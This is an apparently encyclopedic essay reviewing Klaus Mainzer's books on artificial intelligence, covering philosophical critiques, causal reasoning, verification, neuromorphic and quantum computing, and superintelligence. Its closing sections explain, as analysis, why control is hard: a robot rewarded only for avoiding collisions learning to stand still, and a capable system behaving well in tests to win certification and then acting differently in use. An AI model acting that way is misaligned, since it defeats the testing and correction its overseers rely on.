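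Klaus Fischer finds three assumptions in every theory of AI: that a mind could run on any hardware, that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, and that the only mental phenomena that exist are those an outside observer can detect. He objects that rules for combining symbols don't contain their meaning. Mainzer discusses the same point through John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. Mainzer finds the example exaggerated, since even following rules takes practical skill, but agrees that rules alone don't amount to knowing a language. Fischer's argument doesn't affect the working definition, because a route planner can find the shortest way to Munich without understanding what Munich is.

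Louise Röska-Hardy's essay is a problem for Mainzer's view of the mind rather than for his definition. She examines three theories that identify mental processes with physical ones and finds that none can explain why a thought has its particular content. Mainzer writes that thoughts correspond to patterns of active neurons, but this doesn't explain what makes one pattern a thought about a cup and another a thought about a ball.

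Two other essays do affect the definition. Geert Keil criticises the habit of crediting a part of a thinking being with the abilities of the whole. Mainzer lists both brains and organisms as examples of intelligent systems, but one can argue that it is the person who solves a problem, not the brain. Mutschler objects that the computer model presupposes purposes in nature, which natural science has no place for. The word "problem" raises the same difficulty, because a situation is a problem only for someone who wants or needs something. People supply the purpose for machines, and Mainzer could answer that natural selection gives ants a standard of success without anyone intending it. He needs an answer of this kind because his definition is supposed to cover nature as well as technology.

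The two sides are closer on computability than the titles suggest. Holm Tetens argues in the collection that the brain controls all human behaviour, but that real behaviour is too complex for anyone to calculate. Mainzer holds much the same view. He writes that the brain, with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, processes information in ways that nobody can predict in detail, and that its partly random dynamics make free will "at least possible". The step from randomness to free will is weak, because randomness would make a decision harder to predict without making the person any more responsible for it.

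### "More urgent" than gene technology

Mainzer's summary of the 2003 book in the TUM list ends with its only ethical claim. He writes that intelligent machines "will be a more urgent challenge" for humanity, in ethical terms, than today's gene technology.

German readers would have found this a bold comparison, because many of them associated gene technology, the deliberate alteration of genetic material, with the power to change human nature. It was then at the centre of public argument about how far science should go, with disputes over both crops and human beings. The European Union had in effect stopped approving new genetically modified crops in 1998. German law already banned producing embryos for research, and in 2002 parliament allowed scientists to import embryonic stem cells only under strict conditions. In 1999 the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk had caused a scandal with a speech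 about breeding and genetic selection. Two years later Jürgen Habermas warned that people whose parents had chosen their genes might no longer see themselves as authors of their own lives.

Mainzer compares future AI only with today's gene technology, not with future gene technology. His word "urgent" suggests that people will have to deal with a problem soon, not that it will cause more harm. He names no particular danger, gives no date or probability, and doesn't mention a takeover by machines.

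The summary contains no argument for the claim either. Mainzer hints at a reason in his companion book of 2003, where he asks for what purpose computer systems can, should or may develop in an "independent technical co-evolution". If machines become more intelligent partly by becoming more independent, as his later definition implies, people hand over more decisions to them with each advance. Germany also had laws and a national ethics council for the life sciences in 2003 but nothing comparable for AI, which is a reason to call the newer problem more urgent, even if it isn't the greater one.

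Mainzer's own forecasts make information technology and biotechnology hard to rank, however. In 2005 he expected the two fields to grow together, and an artificial nervous system made of living cells would belong to both.

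## What changed in his later books, after deep learning

Deep learning turned neural networks, one topic among several in 2003, into the main method of AI. Go programs lost to average amateurs in 2003, but in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Large language models, neural networks that learn to predict how a text continues, reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Mainzer responded to these changes in a series of books, one of which has gone through three editions.

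### Three editions of one book

*Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial Intelligence – When Do the Machines Take Over?") first came out in 2016. Mainzer again covers logic, evolution, brains, robots and networks, in that order. He gives language its own chapter, from the early chat program ELIZA to talking smartphones, and ends with superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. In the table, a dash means a subject has no chapter of its own.

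| Subject | 2003 | 2016 | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expert systems | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Language | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evolution | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Brains and neural networks | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Robots | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Networks and infrastructure | 6, 7 | 9 | 9 | 9, 10 |
| Space flight | 8 | – | – | – |
| Superintelligence | – | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Safety of AI | – | – | 11 | – |
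| Responsibility | – | – | 12 | – |

The 2016 book opens with a phone assistant called Susanne, who wakes the narrator and reminds him to exercise. His car then drives him to Frankfurt while he reads the newspaper. Mainzer insists that the technology is already feasible, but this was too optimistic about the self-driving car. He reprinted the scene in 2019, along with his definition of an intelligent system, which refers to the 2003 textbook.

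The second edition has a new section on quantum computers and two new chapters. One is about the safety of neural networks as "black boxes", systems whose inner workings nobody can follow in detail. The other is about responsibility and includes China's social scoring, in which authorities rate people by their behaviour. Mainzer sees AI as decisive in a global contest between social systems and asks how people can defend their individual liberties. By 2024 the second edition had about 257,000 accesses on the publisher's website. There are also English and Chinese translations, so it has probably had far more readers than the 2003 introduction.

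Mainzer's third edition came out in 2026. In TUM's chapter list, cars and factories each have a chapter, but safety and responsibility no longer do. He may have moved that material, since self-driving cars were one of his main examples of unclear responsibility. According to the summary, AI is more than the statistical optimisation of data and is beginning to explain and decide. The summary doesn't mention language models or answer the question in the title. It only expresses the hope that people can shape AI to serve them.

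### What chatbots can do

Mainzer's 2025 chapter *Grenzen der KI* is a better guide to his view of language models. He calls ChatGPT a "stochastic machine" that recombines patterns from its training texts. Still, he thinks it simulates much of the background knowledge and intuition that expert systems lacked, and that it passes Turing's test in many areas. He adds that it shows how far journalism and cultural life rely on small variations of familiar patterns.

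He also writes that ChatGPT cannot do even the simplest mathematics. He says it might reproduce the definition of a prime number if the text is somewhere in its memory, but could not decide whether a given number is prime. This was already out of date in 2025. To test 91, one divides by 2, 3, 5 and 7 and finds that 91 = 7 × 13. Language models can write out these steps, or write and run a short program to do them. Like NETtalk, they hold what they have learned in their weights and can apply it to new cases, so they don't depend on looking up stored texts.

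AI later produced much harder mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026) that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The proofs settled a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There is a shortcut for calculating the determinant of a large table, but the proofs confirm that there is no comparable one for the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications the permanent needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

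Mainzer had himself warned against drawing limits too firmly. In a 2022 book, also called *Grenzen der KI*, he and his co-author Reinhard Kahle recall the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 bestseller on what computers can't do. Dreyfus had only found the limits of rule-based programs, and neural networks later overcame many of them. Mainzer and Kahle conclude that such limits apply only to particular systems, fields and stages of development, a conclusion Mainzer should have applied to ChatGPT.

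### Why statistics needs causes

Mainzer is more convincing about causes. He argues that a network that learns from data finds correlations, but a physician needs to know what will happen if a patient takes a drug. In an invented example that shows the difference, a hospital gives a drug to 100 patients, mostly severe cases, and leaves another 100 untreated.

| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
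|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

A program that only compares the totals will conclude that the drug does harm. But it raises the recovery rate by ten points in both groups, and the totals mislead because physicians gave it mainly to the sickest patients. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whom Mainzer cites, writes the two quantities differently:

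P(recovery | drug) = 0.58

P(recovery | do(drug)) = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70.

The first line gives the recovery rate among patients who happened to receive the drug. The second gives the expected rate if the hospital treated everyone, half of whom are severe cases. Without the drug, the same calculation gives 0.60. More data of the same kind would only make the misleading totals more precise. The calculation assumes that nothing besides severity influences both the treatment and the recovery. The table can't show whether this is true, so someone has to know it or run an experiment.

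Mainzer traces the dispute to the 18th century. David Hume held that people merely associate events that often occur together, such as lightning and thunder, whereas Immanuel Kant thought that people can use reason to propose causal laws and test them by experiment. Mainzer sides with Kant and calls statistical learning "blind" without causal knowledge of the field. Jakob Runge makes a similar case in the University of Potsdam's *Recognizing Patterns, Finding Causes* (2026). His example is an image generator that draws hands with six fingers because it has no concept of anatomy. People can correct each picture without teaching the system the rule. Runge proposes causality as a way to join learning with rules, though he warns that this needs much theoretical work.

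The argument counts against learning from passive observation, but not against neural networks in general. Mainzer's small robot changed its surroundings by driving into obstacles and learned from the result, which is a simple kind of experiment. A language model can also learn about causes from people's written accounts of their experiments.

### Tests and proofs

Mainzer also cares about causes for legal reasons. If a self-driving car injures someone, a court may want to know why the car acted as it did. A large network has billions of connections, and statistical physics can describe its overall behaviour without identifying the cause of a single decision. Mainzer concludes that statistical learning isn't enough for safety-critical systems.

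He contrasts testing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Testing can miss errors. A system with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 40 trillion years. A proof can cover every case at once. For example, a neuron with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, a threshold of 1.5 and inputs between 0 and 1 will never fire, because its weighted sum cannot exceed 1.4. For large networks, however, such calculations tend to be too slow or give limits too loose to be useful.

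It is also hard to say exactly what to prove. "The car never hits a pedestrian" is clear in ordinary language, but nobody has an exact formula for which camera images show a pedestrian. And a court doesn't always need an explanation. It judges human drivers without examining their neurons, and it can similarly hold a manufacturer liable for a defective car without tracing the defect to a particular weight in the car's neural network.

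Mainzer and Kahle propose hybrid AI, which combines learning algorithms with logical and knowledge-based methods. They associate symbolic AI with the understanding and statistical learning with perception. They point out that expert systems still work well in car logistics and medical monitoring, although hardly anyone now thinks of them as AI. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts, of which Mainzer is president, presents the English edition as a plea for explainable and reliable AI. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are a good example of the combination, because Aaronson notes that both come in versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules. In 2025 Mainzer had called for connecting machine learning with such proof assistants. He underestimated what the learning system would contribute, but his proposal for making its results trustworthy was sound.

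### Brain-like and quantum computers

By 2025 Mainzer also used "hybrid AI" for a combination of digital, analogue and quantum computing in neuromorphic hardware, which works like nerve cells. The practical reason is to use less energy. Mainzer (2024) points out in *Neuromorphe Computer und Künstliche Intelligenz* that a supercomputer can use as much energy as a small town, while a brain needs only as much power as a light bulb to understand and speak a language.

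Conventional computers spend much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. A memristor avoids some of this. It is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it can store a weight where the calculation takes place. If two memristors have the conductances 0.2 and 0.4 and receive the voltages V₁ and V₂, the currents in a shared wire add up to

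0.2 × V₁ + 0.4 × V₂,

which is the weighted sum a neuron needs. This could save a lot of energy, but it wouldn't make the network any easier to understand. The hardware therefore doesn't solve the problem for which Mainzer and Kahle proposed joining learning with logic. Mainzer treats energy policy similarly in a 2023 book, where he wants Europe to combine several sources instead of betting on one. In TUM (2025), the announcement of his next book, the same idea of an "innovation portfolio" covers chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

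His bolder theoretical claim is that analogue computers, which work with continuous quantities, can overcome the limits of what digital machines can compute. He cites a 1994 result by Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag about networks that feed their outputs back into themselves. Such networks can compute anything a digital computer can if their weights are fractions, and more if the weights can be any real numbers.

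The extra power comes from the infinitely many digits of a real number. In theory, a weight's thousandth binary digit could be 1 if program number 1,000 eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for every other program. The network could then read off answers to a question that no program can decide in general. But whoever built the weight would already need to know those answers. Reading the thousandth digit would also require measuring the weight to about one part in 10³⁰¹, which the slightest electrical noise would make impossible.

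Mainzer also cites Alfred Tarski, who proved that a program can decide whether statements about the real numbers are true if they use only addition, multiplication and order. But Tarski's procedure runs on a digital computer, so it doesn't support the case for analogue hardware. Medical imaging is a more practical example, since a scanner has to reconstruct an image of an organ from indirect measurements. Digital computers can't solve every such problem exactly, but physicians only need a picture that is accurate enough, and Mainzer admits that approximations are often good enough.

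Quantum computers don't extend what is computable. A digital computer can simulate any quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time, so the halting problem remains undecidable for both. Mainzer's summary of *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) is therefore wrong to place quantum computing "beyond the limits of digital Turing computability".

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method that splits large numbers into prime factors in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. The best methods known for digital computers take far longer, but nobody has proved that a fast one cannot exist, so Mainzer goes too far when he writes that quantum mechanics provably makes problems polynomial that are not polynomial for classical computers. A quantum speedup has been proved for searching an unordered list,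 but it is smaller. In a list of a million entries, a digital computer needs about 500,000 look-ups on average, and a quantum computer needs about 800.

| Machine | Computes what no digital computer can? | Provably faster? |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue network with infinitely precise weights | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper |
| Analogue network with real components | No known case | No general proof |
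| Quantum computer, factoring | No | Not proved |
| Quantum computer, searching a list | No | Yes, about √N look-ups instead of N |

### Would a superintelligence stay within limits?

In the 2016 book, Mainzer discusses a prediction he associates with Silicon Valley, that AI will replace humans after a point called the "singularity". He replies that even a superintelligence would be subject to the laws of logic, mathematics and physics. This is true, since no increase in speed would let a machine solve the halting problem or send a signal faster than light.

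But people are subject to the same laws, as Mainzer says of undecidable problems, so the limits don't give them an advantage. Neither a chess program nor a grandmaster can calculate every possible game, yet the program wins. Whether people stay in control depends on how their abilities compare with the machine's, and a machine could far surpass them without coming near any theoretical limit.

One of these limits even makes control harder. Suppose an inspector had a method that determined, for every program, whether it would ever delete a certain file. Someone could take any program that doesn't touch the file and add a final instruction that deletes the file. The new program would delete the file if and only if the original program stops, so the inspector could use the method to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Engineers can still write programs simple enough to check, but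 no method can check every program.

Mainzer also wrote in 2016 that faster supercomputers change nothing about the logical and mathematical foundations "proved by human intelligence". Those foundations still hold, but AI now adds to them too. The AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, for example, are about the limits of computation. In 2022 Mainzer and Kahle doubted that AI could ever find solutions the way mathematicians do, but they didn't rule it out.

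Mainzer uses these limits to call for basic research "so that the algorithms don't get out of hand", but he doesn't claim that the limits make people safe. He then turns to what people should do.

### Technikgestaltung

Mainzer argues for Technikgestaltung, the deliberate shaping of technology towards human purposes. He connects it with the Augsburg institute of the late 1990s, whose programme already included data protection and "teledemocracy". In *Leben als Maschine?* (2010) he writes that growing autonomy creates problems of control, ethics and law. He argues that everything from artificial microorganisms to robots should serve people, with the human being as the measure of technology. By 2016 he had dropped the human being as the measure of intelligence, but he kept this ethical standard and held that AI must prove itself as a service to society.

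"Service" is a vague standard, however, because a government could describe social scoring as a service that makes citizens more honest. In 2025 Mainzer uses a more precise standard, human dignity and autonomy as protected by the basic rights in democratic constitutions. That standard gives citizens grounds to object to a scoring system even if it works efficiently and most people approve of it.

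In practice, Technikgestaltung requires tests, verification and certificates for AI programs, along with standards that define what a certificate means. Mainzer worked on this as a member of the steering group for Germany's AI standardisation roadmap. These measures suit products with a known purpose, such as a medical device for recognising tumours.

They are less suited to a system that has learned the wrong goal. If engineers reward a robot only for avoiding collisions, it may learn to stand still. This failure is easy to spot, but a more capable system could behave well in every test because good behaviour earns approval there, be certified, and then act differently in use. Verification wouldn't help unless engineers could state the intended goal exactly, and while they can take their aims from basic rights, these don't specify how to build those aims into a network.

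Mainzer comes closest to the problem in his 2025 chapter, where he compares chatbots to indoctrinated people, whose misconduct one can never rule out. But he is writing about discrimination learned from training texts. The remedy he mentions is to correct the system afterwards, which only works if people notice the fault and the system lets them correct it.
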